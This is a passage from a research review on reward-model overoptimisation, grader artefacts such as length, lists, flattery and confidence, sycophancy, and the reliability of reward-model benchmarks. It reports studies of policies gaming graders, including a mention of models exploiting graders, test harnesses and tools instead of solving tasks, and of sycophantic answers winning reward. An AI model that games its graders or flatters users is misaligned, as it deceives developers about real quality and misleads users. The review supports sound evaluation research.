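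The correction works only if the developer knows how much of the variation in scores is real, which takes some outside measure of quality. That estimate must also hold for the outputs that optimisation produces. Bastani and colleagues show that a model can be accurate and well calibrated on past decisions and still be badly wrong about the new decisions an optimiser chooses, because the model is most likely to have overrated those.

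Rescaling also doesn't fix a comparison between systems. Halving the scores from A's grader corrects A's reported gain from 2.0 to 1.0, but it also cuts B's from 1.5 to 0.75, so A still wins. No single scale works for both because a policy trained on the grader needs a different correction from one that wasn't.

Best-of-n can mislead only to a limited extent if very large errors are rare. Afrin and Shihab prove that when the errors have tails no thicker than a normal distribution's, the winner's score exceeds its quality by at most √(2σ_E² log n) on average, apart from constant offsets. This limit holds even if errors depend on quality. With σ_E = 1, it is about 2.4 for n = 16 and 3.7 for n = 1,000.

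### When real quality falls

In the idealised model, real quality always rises, although by less than the grader's scores. In real training, quality can eventually fall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained policies on small reward models and checked them with a larger one that stood in for human judgement. The larger model's scores rose and then fell, while the small models' scores kept climbing. Independent, normally distributed errors cannot produce that pattern.

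*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimising a measure can break its link to the goal. The idealised model shows the regressional variant, in which selecting for a high score also selects for noise, so the winner's quality is predictably lower than its score.

The extremal form occurs when optimisation produces outputs unlike those on which the measure was reliable. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on answers whose quality always increased with length. The model may learn that longer is always better, and optimisation then produces answers so long that this is no longer true. They believe this form mainly caused the fall in their experiments.

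Quality can rise and then fall as the search grows. Suppose a grader scores every answer correctly except for the one in 1,000 that contains a strange phrase. That answer gets a score of 10, although its quality is average, at 0. The quality of the other answers follows a standard normal distribution. With best-of-16, the phrase seldom appears, and the winner's average quality is 1.74 against an average score of 1.90. With best-of-1,000, the phrase appears 63% of the time, and average quality drops to 1.19 while the average score rises to about 7.5. A developer who relied on this grader would conclude that the larger search had greatly improved the answers.

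The grader can also fail over a larger region. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated a grader that was correct except at the top of its range, and the real quality of the best-of-n winner still fell once n was large enough. Suppose the grader is wrong only about its top-scoring 5% of answers. A sample of 50 has a 92% chance of containing at least one of them, and whenever it does, the winner is an answer the grader has misjudged.

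The frequency of extreme errors therefore matters as much as their average size. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a weak effect when errors are normally distributed. If errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than quality has, then among the highest scores, a higher score means lower quality.

A KL penalty may not prevent this. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous ones are not especially rare, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence and no real improvement. It only has to produce the most overrated answers slightly more often, which barely increases the divergence. If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty keeps improving real quality.

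The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to be light-tailed. They suggest that the decline seen by Gao and colleagues came instead from a dependence between error and quality, and they give an example of such a dependence. In their example, quality follows a standard normal distribution. The grader is right about answers with a quality below −1 or above 1, but its errors on the rest have an average of zero and a standard deviation of 2. Answers scoring above 1 then have an average quality of about 0.74. For answers scoring above 3, the average is only about 0.34, because most of them are middling answers that the grader overrated by chance. Being more selective therefore makes the results worse, even though the grader is unbiased at every level of quality.

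Manheim and Garrabrant's causal form of Goodhart's law occurs when a feature accompanies quality without producing it. Gao and colleagues suggest that informative answers tend to be both long and good. A reward model may learn to reward length because it correlates with quality in the training data, but a policy can add length without adding information.

In the adversarial form, an agent with its own goals exploits the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story of a cobra bounty in colonial India that led people to breed cobras for the reward. Gao and colleagues thought the models of 2022 were too weak for adversarial strategies, but warned that more capable models might break the trends they had measured. Lambert now describes models that exploit graders, test harnesses and tools instead of solving the task. In such cases, even a grader's past accuracy is a poor guide to how well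 it grades now, because the policy's outputs depend on what the grader fails to detect.

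## Artefacts that graders reward beyond quality

A grader's error inflates a measured gain when it follows a pattern that the policy can learn. Many known patterns involve visible features of an answer, such as length, formatting, confident tone and agreement with the user. An artefact is a feature whose reward from the grader exceeds its contribution to quality. Suppose extra detail makes an answer 0.2 points better for its readers, but the grader adds 0.7 points for the extra length. Length is then an artefact even though the longer answer is better, and the grader's error is 0.5 points.

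### When a preference is an error

A developer must know how much a feature contributes to quality before calling a reward model's preference for it an error. Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if average quality does not depend on it among answers with the same prompt and the same other features. Length rarely fits that definition completely. In the studies they review, reward-model scores rise with length when the added words carry information, and the rise levels off beyond roughly 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). Another of those studies tested two ways of correcting reward models for length, and both more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer.

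Readers are a sensible standard for length and formatting, because lists and short answers are largely meant to make reading easier. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared graders with readers on pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, either length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness, with 100 queries for each. A language model rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both versions carried traces of rewriting. Three people judged each pair, and their majority verdict was the standard for four open reward models and three prompted judges.

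The reward models disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of pairs, and on more than half of the pairs testing jargon or vagueness. They chose lists almost 90% of the time, but people chose them about as often, so the two disagreed on only 12.6% of those pairs. For short questions to a chatbot, the models' strong preference for lists therefore mostly matched what readers wanted. The same preference could still be an error for an essay or a letter of condolence, which the study did not test.

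The training labels partly explain the difference. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data, annotators picked the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer had one. The equivalent figure for jargon was 54.4%. Adding jargon to a plain answer doesn't add the expertise that may accompany jargon in ordinary answers.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models on extra pairs with one of the five features added to the worse answer. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. For lists it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the retraining corrected for a preference that had already roughly matched people's.

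### Length, from labels to policy

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tracks response length through every stage of RLHF with the 7-billion-parameter Llama model. The study uses three sets of comparisons: human judgements of answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on a technical forum (Stack), and machine-generated preferences between dialogue replies (RLCD).

| Dataset | Labels that favour the longer answer | Correlation of reward with length | Average tokens before and after training | Share of reward gain left at equal length |
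|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 | 27% |

The WebGPT labels favoured longer answers only slightly, yet among eight answers to the same prompt, the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues compared the reward model's scores for the two answers in each training pair. In most pairs, the scores were nearly equal. When they differed clearly, the model usually favoured the longer answer, including in the great majority of the pairs it got badly wrong. The reward model learned little from the noisy labels besides length, which was an easy pattern to learn.

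The policy learned to prefer longer answers from the reward model. Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, almost all of the gain in reward disappeared. More of it remained on Stack, perhaps because the answers there were already close to the length limit.

One experiment replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for approaching a target length. According to simulated human judges, the resulting policies beat the starting model 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Policies trained on the real reward models beat it 58%, 58% and 63% of the time.

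The simulated judges may also have favoured length, as Singhal and colleagues warn, but that cannot fully explain the result. On WebGPT, choosing the longest of eight samples from the starting model gave answers averaging 141 tokens and a win rate of 48%, while the policy trained on the formula won 56% of the time with answers averaging only 118 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty prevented mere padding, so the policy lengthened its answers by describing more. The preference for length was therefore partly an artefact, but rewarding length was also a crude way to get better answers.

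Newer reward models seem to depend on length much less. Lamparth and colleagues had five reward models, four of them recent, score 64 answers to each of several hundred prompts. The average correlation between score and length among answers to the same prompt ranged from −0.06 to 0.17. The prompts and policies differ from those used in 2023, so the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large.

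### Agreement and confidence

Readers' choices are a poorer standard for judging a response's agreement with the user, because people who hold a mistaken belief may enjoy hearing it confirmed. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval in ways the user would not want on reflection, for example by endorsing a false claim. It is easy to identify when a question has a known answer, but much harder on matters of opinion or when a user who objects might be right. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) add in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that research on sycophancy does not measure how people perceive the responses it labels sycophantic.

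The main early study is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, in which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for sycophancy at all three stages. To study the labels, they took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data, had GPT-4 describe each pair using 23 features, and fitted a statistical model to predict which answer people had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made people more likely to choose an answer, and no single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

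"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on prompts about 266 misconceptions. The model scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. This comparison favoured the sycophantic answer, which was the best of 4,096 attempts, while the correction gave no explanation. The sycophantic answer usually lost to a correction with an explanation, but it still won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Crowd workers without internet access also preferred the truth less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

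Selecting the best of up to 32 answers with this reward model reduced two kinds of sycophancy, but two kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. A version of the reward model given a user's request for truthful answers always selected less sycophantic ones. In a harder test with a policy instructed to be sycophantic, selecting the best of 4,096 answers left about 75% of answers to the hardest misconceptions sycophantic, compared with about 25% with a perfect grader. The reward model's main fault in these tests was removing too little sycophancy rather than creating it.

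Later work also traces part of the behaviour to earlier training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Every base model, before any chat training, already shifted towards an answer that the prompt attributed to someone, and shifted further for a professor than for an unreliable source. The tendency to drop a stated answer after the user objected was largely absent from base models but present in every later version. Some of those versions had only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, so preference training cannot be the sole cause. If deference exists before a round of training and does not change during it, it also adds nothing to the gain measured across that round.

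In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, people chose the flattering answer about half the time, while the prompted judges, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time. The reward models chose it slightly less often than people did, but disagreed with the majority on 40.6% of pairs. A grader can therefore choose flattering answers about as often as people do and still often disagree with them about which answer is better.

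Expressed confidence is easier to judge because developers can compare it with accuracy. A model that says it is 90% sure should be right about 90% of the time. Studies reviewed by Lamparth and colleagues found that annotators mark down answers that express uncertainty and notice fewer factual errors in assertive ones. Reward models similarly give an otherwise identical answer a higher score when it states higher confidence, and some score a confident wrong answer above a hedged correct one.

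### Adjusting scores for length and style

Evaluators can adjust a grader's results without changing the grader. AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares a system's answers with those of a baseline system, has offered a length-controlled win rate since 2024. A regression predicts each verdict from the system, the prompt and the difference in length. The benchmark then reports the win rate that the regression predicts for answers of equal length. Chatbot Arena's style control makes a similar adjustment to results from human votes, accounting for headings, lists and bold text as well as length.

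In simplified form, both methods add a term to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(a beats b) = σ(s_a − s_b + γd)

Here s_a and s_b are the two systems' strengths, d is the difference in length or style, and γ is how strongly that difference affects the verdict. Suppose system A wins 75% of its comparisons with B, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.10. If A's longer answers account for 0.80 of that, removing their effect leaves 0.30, which corresponds to an adjusted win rate of 57%.

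The adjustment assumes that the whole effect of length, after allowing for each system's strength, should be removed. If A's answers are longer because they explain more, the adjustment also removes some credit for real quality. It also assumes that γ is much the same for every prompt, although length probably helps more in a tutorial than in an answer to a yes-or-no question. It needs data in which length and strength vary separately. If A's answers are always longer than B's by the same amount, we cannot tell from those comparisons alone how much of A's advantage comes from length.

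A style-controlled ranking on Arena estimates which system voters would prefer if the styles were equal. This is useful for comparing content, but it is not a corrected measure of what voters liked, because they did prefer the answers they chose.

Length control also doesn't fully remove the effect of length. In an experiment that Lamparth and colleagues cite, researchers told one model to write answers of different lengths, and its length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate varied between 23% and 29%. More importantly, adjusting for length does not correct for artefacts that nobody has measured.

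### When removing one artefact strengthens another

Developers can instead correct the reward before training, for example by subtracting a penalty for length. Lamparth and colleagues warn that the policy may then exploit a different artefact, a problem they call reward bias substitution. They define it as a correction changing another spurious feature of the policy's answers without raising their real quality.

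They demonstrated it with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and a recent open reward model from Skywork. The reinforcement-learning algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to a prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. The researchers subtracted λ reward points for every 100 tokens and trained four copies of the model at each of three values of λ. They then tested accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions with known answers.

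| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer carries more confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

On open-ended questions, the policy with the largest penalty was wrong far more often and slightly more confident. Training without the penalty did not have these effects, so the penalty was responsible. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed them and concluded that the penalty worked. The policy's tendency to abandon correct answers when challenged did not change significantly.

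The cause of this damage is less certain. Lamparth and colleagues argue that a length penalty discourages hedging because hedging takes words, and that the reward model already favours confident answers. But they did not test whether the reward model's preference for confidence drove the change. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.24 without a penalty and by 0.43 with the largest one. Of this 0.19 increase, 0.15 came from lower accuracy and only 0.04 from higher confidence. The penalty may therefore have lowered accuracy in some other way, and the overconfidence may be mostly a result of that. The experiment also covered only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

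#### Why a fixed test set cannot detect it

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, called an audit set. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on such a set can reliably show whether the correction removed a bias or relocated it, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer. This is because the outcome also depends on how features correlate in the answers of the model being trained, and those correlations can differ from the ones in the audit set.

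An example based on their proof shows how this works. Suppose a reward is the sum of length, confidence and quality, all on a common scale, and a developer removes the length term. In the audit set the three features are unrelated, so the corrected reward no longer depends on length there, and the check succeeds. By the covariance rule for KL-penalised training, with β = 1, removing the term changes the average of any other feature by minus its covariance with length in the model's own answers. Four different starting models then give four different outcomes:

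| Covariance of length with confidence | Covariance of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful correction |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Every row has the same audit set and the same two versions of the reward, so any audit score would also be the same in every row. In the third row, the starting model's longer answers are better and more hedged, and removing the reward for length makes its answers worse and more confident.

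The term "substitution" can mislead, because the definition counts any change in another spurious feature, including a decrease. In the published proof, the second feature falls in both cases that involve a change. Reversing the sign of one covariance, as in the table, produces a true relocation, so the theorem's conclusion still holds.

The theorem also has an exception. If the audit answers come from the starting model and the developer knows β, the developer can reweight the answers to estimate what the trained policy will do. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting model rarely writes.

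A length correction can nearly remove the correlation between reward and length across pooled prompts without reducing it among answers to the same prompt. One published method estimates the average reward at each length and subtracts it. Across five reward models, it cut the average strength of the correlation from 0.32 to 0.04 when Lamparth and colleagues pooled answers to all the AlpacaEval prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, which are the ones that best-of-n compares, the average strength rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. Best-of-64 selection with the corrected reward did better than with the original for two reward models, worse for two and about the same for one. The differences were at most two percentage points, so the test gives more reason to doubt the pooled correlation as a check than to think the correction does serious harm.

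#### What can detect it

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that a developer can distinguish these outcomes by comparing answers from policies optimised with and without the correction, and measuring the change in real quality and in every spurious feature of interest. This half of the result is almost true by definition, since those changes define the outcomes, but it is useful for deciding what to measure. They recommend running best-of-n or a short training run with at least two different starting models, and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness, though a clean result covers only the features tracked.

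Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting reward biases, and none reported enough evidence to establish a successful correction. Real quality fell in at least one setting for five of them, including two that they retested. Another twelve reported better policies without tracking enough other features, and the remaining thirteen did not isolate or measure the correction's effect on the policy's quality. Most of these methods may well work, since the survey found missing evidence much more often than failure. Its standard for success is also demanding, because a method that improves quality while making answers slightly more confident does not count as a clean success.

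### When both graders reward the same artefact

All of these checks need a measure of quality that does not reward the artefact. In the length-penalty experiment, the loss of accuracy was visible because answers were scored against TriviaQA's answer key. If the developer had instead used a judge that controls for length but favours confident answers, the policy with the largest penalty could have scored well on length and gained points for confidence, and the developer might have reported an improvement.

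A grader from another developer may still reward artefacts that a policy learned in training. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, both the open reward models and the three commercial judges favoured vague answers more often than people did. A policy that learned vagueness from one of those reward models could therefore score better with a judge that had no part in its training. Training on those reward models would be less likely to raise scores through flattery, because they did not share the judges' strong preference for it.

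Gehrmann's experiment on judging summaries also suggests that unrelated judges can have a lot in common. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each matched the human labels at most 74% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have agreed with each other on at most about 62% of summaries, but they agreed on 89%. Human raters agree only 73% of the time on this task, so some of the shared mistakes may be errors in the labels. Gehrmann reads the agreement as a sign that the two judges respond to similar features of the text. If one of those features is an artefact and training makes it more common, both judges will score the change as an improvement in quality.

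## What a grader's accuracy on fixed test sets shows

A developer who wants to reuse a reward model as an evaluator can measure the errors that inflate its scores by comparing its judgments with people's on a fixed set of answers. If the two usually agree on that set, it seems sensible to trust the grader's scores for the finished policy as well.

### The case for reusing the training grader

Meta developed Llama 2-Chat through five rounds of RLHF. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the team compared candidate models in each round by their scores from the latest reward models, which saved time and money, and used human evaluation only for the major versions. To test whether the scores were suitable for this purpose, the team had three annotators rate answers on a seven-point scale. The reward scores were well calibrated overall with the human ratings.

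The in-house reward models also matched Meta's standards better than GPT-4 did. They were trained on more than 1.4 million comparisons that annotators made under Meta's own guidelines. On held-out comparisons, the helpfulness model agreed with the annotators 63.2% of the time and the safety model 64.5%, against 58.6% and 58.1% for GPT-4. These averages look low because many pairs were almost equal in quality. When annotators called one answer significantly better, the safety model picked it 94% of the time and the helpfulness model 81%, but both figures were about 55% when annotators saw hardly any difference. Grading with GPT-4 would therefore have avoided using the same models for training and evaluation, but its judgments would have differed from the annotators' more often.

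Touvron and colleagues took precautions against Goodhart's law. Before each round, they collected new comparisons of answers from the latest versions of the policy to keep the reward models accurate on its current outputs. They also scored the policy with a more general reward model trained on open-source preference data, and saw no sign that their own reward models' scores were drifting away from human preferences. But their own models had also learned partly from open-source preference data, so they probably shared some comparisons and errors with the general model, which weakens this check.

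The choice of judge changed the measured result. Meta's reward models scored Llama 2-Chat above ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety from the third round onwards. Touvron and colleagues acknowledged that these models might favour Llama 2-Chat, so they repeated the comparison with GPT-4 as the judge. The win rate fell, but the final version still won more than 60% of the time. Human raters, who saw a different set of about 4,000 prompts, preferred the largest Llama 2-Chat in 36% of comparisons and called 31.5% a tie. Excluding ties, it won about 53% of the time.

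The reward models, GPT-4 and the human raters all put Llama 2-Chat ahead, so the reward models got the direction right. The shrinking lead is consistent with inflation from using the same reward models for training and grading. But it doesn't measure that inflation cleanly, because the human raters saw different prompts and GPT-4 was worse than the reward models at predicting the preferences of Meta's annotators.

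Accuracy also helps to weed out bad evaluators. In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) trained the chatbot Alpaca-7B with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and had people score its answers. They divided each test set into five parts and compared the average human score for each part with the average reward. The averages from Starling-34B, an open reward model, followed the human scores reasonably well, but those from GPT-J, an older one, did not. Starling-34B had also been more accurate on a fixed test set of mixed pairs, where it picked the better answer 80% of the time, against 67% for GPT-J. On pairs that tested harmlessness, GPT-J did worse than guessing.

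More accurate reward models also trained better policies. Liu and colleagues ran PPO with four reward models of about 7 billion parameters. The policy trained on the most accurate one beat the test set's preferred answers in 80% of human comparisons and lost 2%. The policy trained on the least accurate one won 51% and lost 25%. However, the rewards recorded during training were highest for the worst policy and lowest for the best. Reward models use different scales, so raw scores from different models can't be used to compare policies.

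These results support choosing an accurate grader, but they don't show whether such a grader stays reliable when it scores a policy it was used to train, because the graders used for training in that PPO comparison were all smaller than Starling-34B.

### How benchmarks measure accuracy

Most reward-model benchmarks use the same basic measure:

accuracy = share of prompts on which the better answer gets the highest score

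RewardBench, which Lambert and colleagues released in 2024, measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. It has 2,985 such pairs, one per prompt, and guessing would score 50%. The pairs cover ordinary chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. In some pairs, one answer contains working code and the other contains a bug.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder by setting one good answer against three bad ones, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%. A grader that prefers the good answer to each bad one 80% of the time would prefer it to all three only 51% of the time if the comparisons were independent. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are previously unpublished requests from real users. The section on ties uses questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and checks whether a grader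 scores every correct answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one correct answer over another. Leading reward models scored at least 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which checks graders against human votes and known answers. PPE includes 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena on pairs of answers by 20 chatbots. It also includes 2,555 prompts from tests of knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following, with 32 answers to each prompt from a single model. These answers suit a test of best-of-n, because the grader must find a correct one among many similar attempts.

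PPE also measures how well a grader ranks whole systems. It ranks the 20 chatbots by the grader's verdicts and calculates the rank correlation with the order from human votes. Ranking systems is closer to an evaluator's job than picking the better of two answers, and a grader can do well at one and poorly at the other.

### Whether accuracy predicts the result of training

A reward model's accuracy is a good guide to how well it does at best-of-n, where it picks the best of several answers. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers from one language model on seven tests, most of which had answers that a program could check. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose. *RM-Bench* (2024), another benchmark, found the same tendency for code and mathematics.

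The PPE researchers, Frick and colleagues, ran an end-to-end test of nine popular reward models by training a policy with each. All nine reward models had done well on RewardBench. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model scored the answers, and the highest-scoring one became the preferred answer in a pair, with the other drawn at random from that model's ranking. The researchers trained one policy on each set of pairs with DPO and released all nine policies anonymously on Chatbot Arena in September 2024. These policies and three Llama models without this training received 12,190 votes in six days.

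| Reward model | Accuracy on human votes | Rank correlation over 20 chatbots | Arena score of the policy trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
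| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

The starting model scored 1178, with a margin of error of about 10 points. The best policy scored 38 points higher, which means it would win about 55% of direct comparisons with the starting model. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the starting model, so human voters saw no benefit from their training. DPO had pushed each of those four towards the answers that its reward model scored highest, so that reward model would probably have given it a higher score than the starting model.

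Accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor of the Arena scores. Rank correlation was almost unrelated to them, and RewardBench scores correlated negatively with them. The strongest correlation, 0.80, was with a reward model's accuracy on the kinds of prompt where it did worst. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit a reward model's weakness in any one area, so strength elsewhere does not make up for it.

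Nine policies are too few to establish much about which measure is best. A correlation of 0.80 from nine points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.96. The best correlation is also probably too high because of the winner's curse, since the researchers compared many measures and prompt categories here too. The negative result for RewardBench is weak evidence because all nine reward models came from near the top of its ranking, and a test can separate good graders from bad ones without ordering the good ones correctly. The experiment also used a single starting model and only DPO, which trains on answers collected in advance.

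Similarly, Malik and colleagues found that extra accuracy helped little above a modest threshold. They used PPO, in which the reward model scores new answers as the policy changes, to train 17 policies from one starting model that averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models that did badly on RewardBench 2 produced poor policies, but reward models scoring anywhere from about 50 to 68 produced policies with similar results, close to the 60.3 of a comparable model trained with DPO.

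Some of the highest-scoring reward models failed to improve the policy because they were based on a different version of Llama than the policy. Results were also worse when the reward model had been trained on different kinds of prompts from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for successful RLHF. They advise developers to use a high-scoring reward model's training recipe on their own starting model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

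The contrast with best-of-n makes sense. In the best-of-n test, the reward model chose among ordinary answers from a fixed model, and benchmark answers are much like those answers. In PPO, each update changes the answers that the reward model scores next.

### Ranking systems and choosing answers

Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had the lowest accuracy of the nine reward models in the table but was the best of them at ranking chatbots. A baseline that favours longer answers had an accuracy of 59.8%, higher than three of the nine, but its ranking of the chatbots had a correlation of only 0.34 with the human ranking.

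A grader can rank systems well despite many mistakes because random mistakes average out. If its verdicts favour the better of two chatbots only 53% of the time, one verdict is nearly worthless, but 5,000 verdicts would almost certainly identify the better chatbot. A bias towards longer answers doesn't average out, because some chatbots write longer answers than others on most prompts.

In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, a summary of their own benchmark, Frick, Li and colleagues suggest that accuracy may matter more for training and rank correlation more for evaluation. This helps the case for reward models as evaluators, since one that works poorly for training may still rank systems well. But the benchmark's 20 chatbots were existing products from many developers, so a grader that ranks them correctly could still overrate a policy trained on that grader's scores.

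A judge with a good average score can still be poor at choosing the best answer to a prompt. Many teams would have accepted GPT-5's overall correlation with the reference labels in Landesberg's test. But when it had to choose the best of four answers to a prompt, it was right 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Its choices achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have achieved over random ones.

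The scoring format caused part of the trouble. GPT-5 gave two similar answers the same score in about two thirds of cases, which left the choice between them to chance. When Landesberg asked it to compare two answers directly, it captured 61% of the possible improvement, against 21% when it scored the same answers separately. Some of those pairs were deliberately easy, so 61% is probably too high for ordinary use. The gap still shows that a grader's accuracy depends on how it is used, so a leaderboard figure may not hold when a developer uses the same model in another way.

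### How accuracy ages

Accuracy can also decline when the answers come from stronger models. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained nine judges using three language models and three training methods. Each judge learned from pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, to olympiad-style mathematics problems. These answers came from four relatively weak models, such as Gemma 2 and Qwen 2. The researchers then tested the judges on answers from five stronger models, including Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3.

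All nine judges were less accurate on the stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. A stronger model's mistakes may be harder for any judge to spot, so this drop alone doesn't prove that the judges were out of date. But on the same test answers, judges trained on the stronger models' answers did better in every case, by 0.3 to 7.6 points, which shows that out-of-date training data was part of the problem.

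"Age" is a loose term for this effect, since Singh and colleagues grouped the models by strength. One of the "newer" models, Qwen-2.5-7B, came out in September 2024, a month before Ministral-8B, one of the "older" ones. The practical lesson is much the same, because developers mostly want to grade models stronger than the last ones. For two of the three models, training an old judge further on the newer answers worked about as well as training a new one from scratch.

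Almost all the judges were less accurate on new questions than on new answers to questions they had seen in training, and the largest drop was 10.2 points. A developer who tests a judge on familiar questions may therefore overestimate its accuracy on a new benchmark.

None of the models in this study had trained against the judges. Their answers differed from the judges' training data only because they came from better or otherwise different models, and that was enough to reduce the judges' accuracy. A policy trained on a judge's scores also moves away from the answers in the judge's training data, and towards whatever the judge overrates.

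### When the benchmark becomes the target

Goodhart's law can also affect reward model benchmarks, since developers compete for high scores on them. Zhilin Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, argues that this has made public benchmarks untrustworthy. His main example is an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, trained on 40 million comparisons, which set records on every benchmark its developers reported. Wang found this hard to believe, partly because the model matched a leading reasoning model on difficult problems using a tiny fraction of the computation. Skywork had not released the training data, and its report included no test of the model in RLHF.

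Wang therefore looked for indirect evidence in JudgeBench, a benchmark built from hard reasoning and knowledge questions. The prompts for its knowledge questions include an instruction to repeat the letter of the answer five times, as in "KKKKK", which has nothing to do with whether the answer is right. When Wang removed this instruction from the prompts and the repeated letters from the answers, the Skywork model's accuracy fell from 80.5% to 66.9%. Four other Skywork models of similar size lost between 4.6 and 5.9 points.

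This is good evidence that part of the high score depended on the benchmark's format, but weaker evidence that the training data contained the benchmark, which Wang calls possible but not certain. The test has only 154 questions, so the extra loss compared with the other models is about 12 to 14 questions. Malik and colleagues found a milder sign of the same problem. Scores on the two versions of RewardBench matched less closely for other developers' reward models than for the ones the team trained, which may mean that some developers had tuned their models to the first version.

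Wang's title goes too far, however. Another Skywork model, trained on less data than the one he criticises, leads the published RewardBench 2 results with 84.1%, and most of that benchmark's prompts were new. This suggests that the Skywork models have real skill but also depend somewhat on familiar formats. RewardBench 2 scores also predicted best-of-n results, so the benchmark has some value. Wang's remedies are more moderate than his title. He wants leaderboards to label models by how open their training data is, and the questions in some benchmarks to be kept secret. He also suggests testing reward models by training the same policy with each one, though he expects this to be expensive.

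### What accuracy establishes

A secret benchmark with perfect labels would still leave a gap, because accuracy is an average over the answers in the test:

accuracy = sum over types of pair of (share of pairs of that type × accuracy on that type)

Suppose a grader always prefers an answer with an invented citation to a better answer without one, and judges 90% of all other pairs correctly. If 2% of the test pairs are of the first kind, its accuracy on the test set is 0.98 × 90%, or about 88%. A policy trained on this grader learns to invent citations. If half of the comparisons between the new policy and the old one are then of the first kind, the unchanged grader's accuracy across all the comparisons is 45%, which is worse than guessing.

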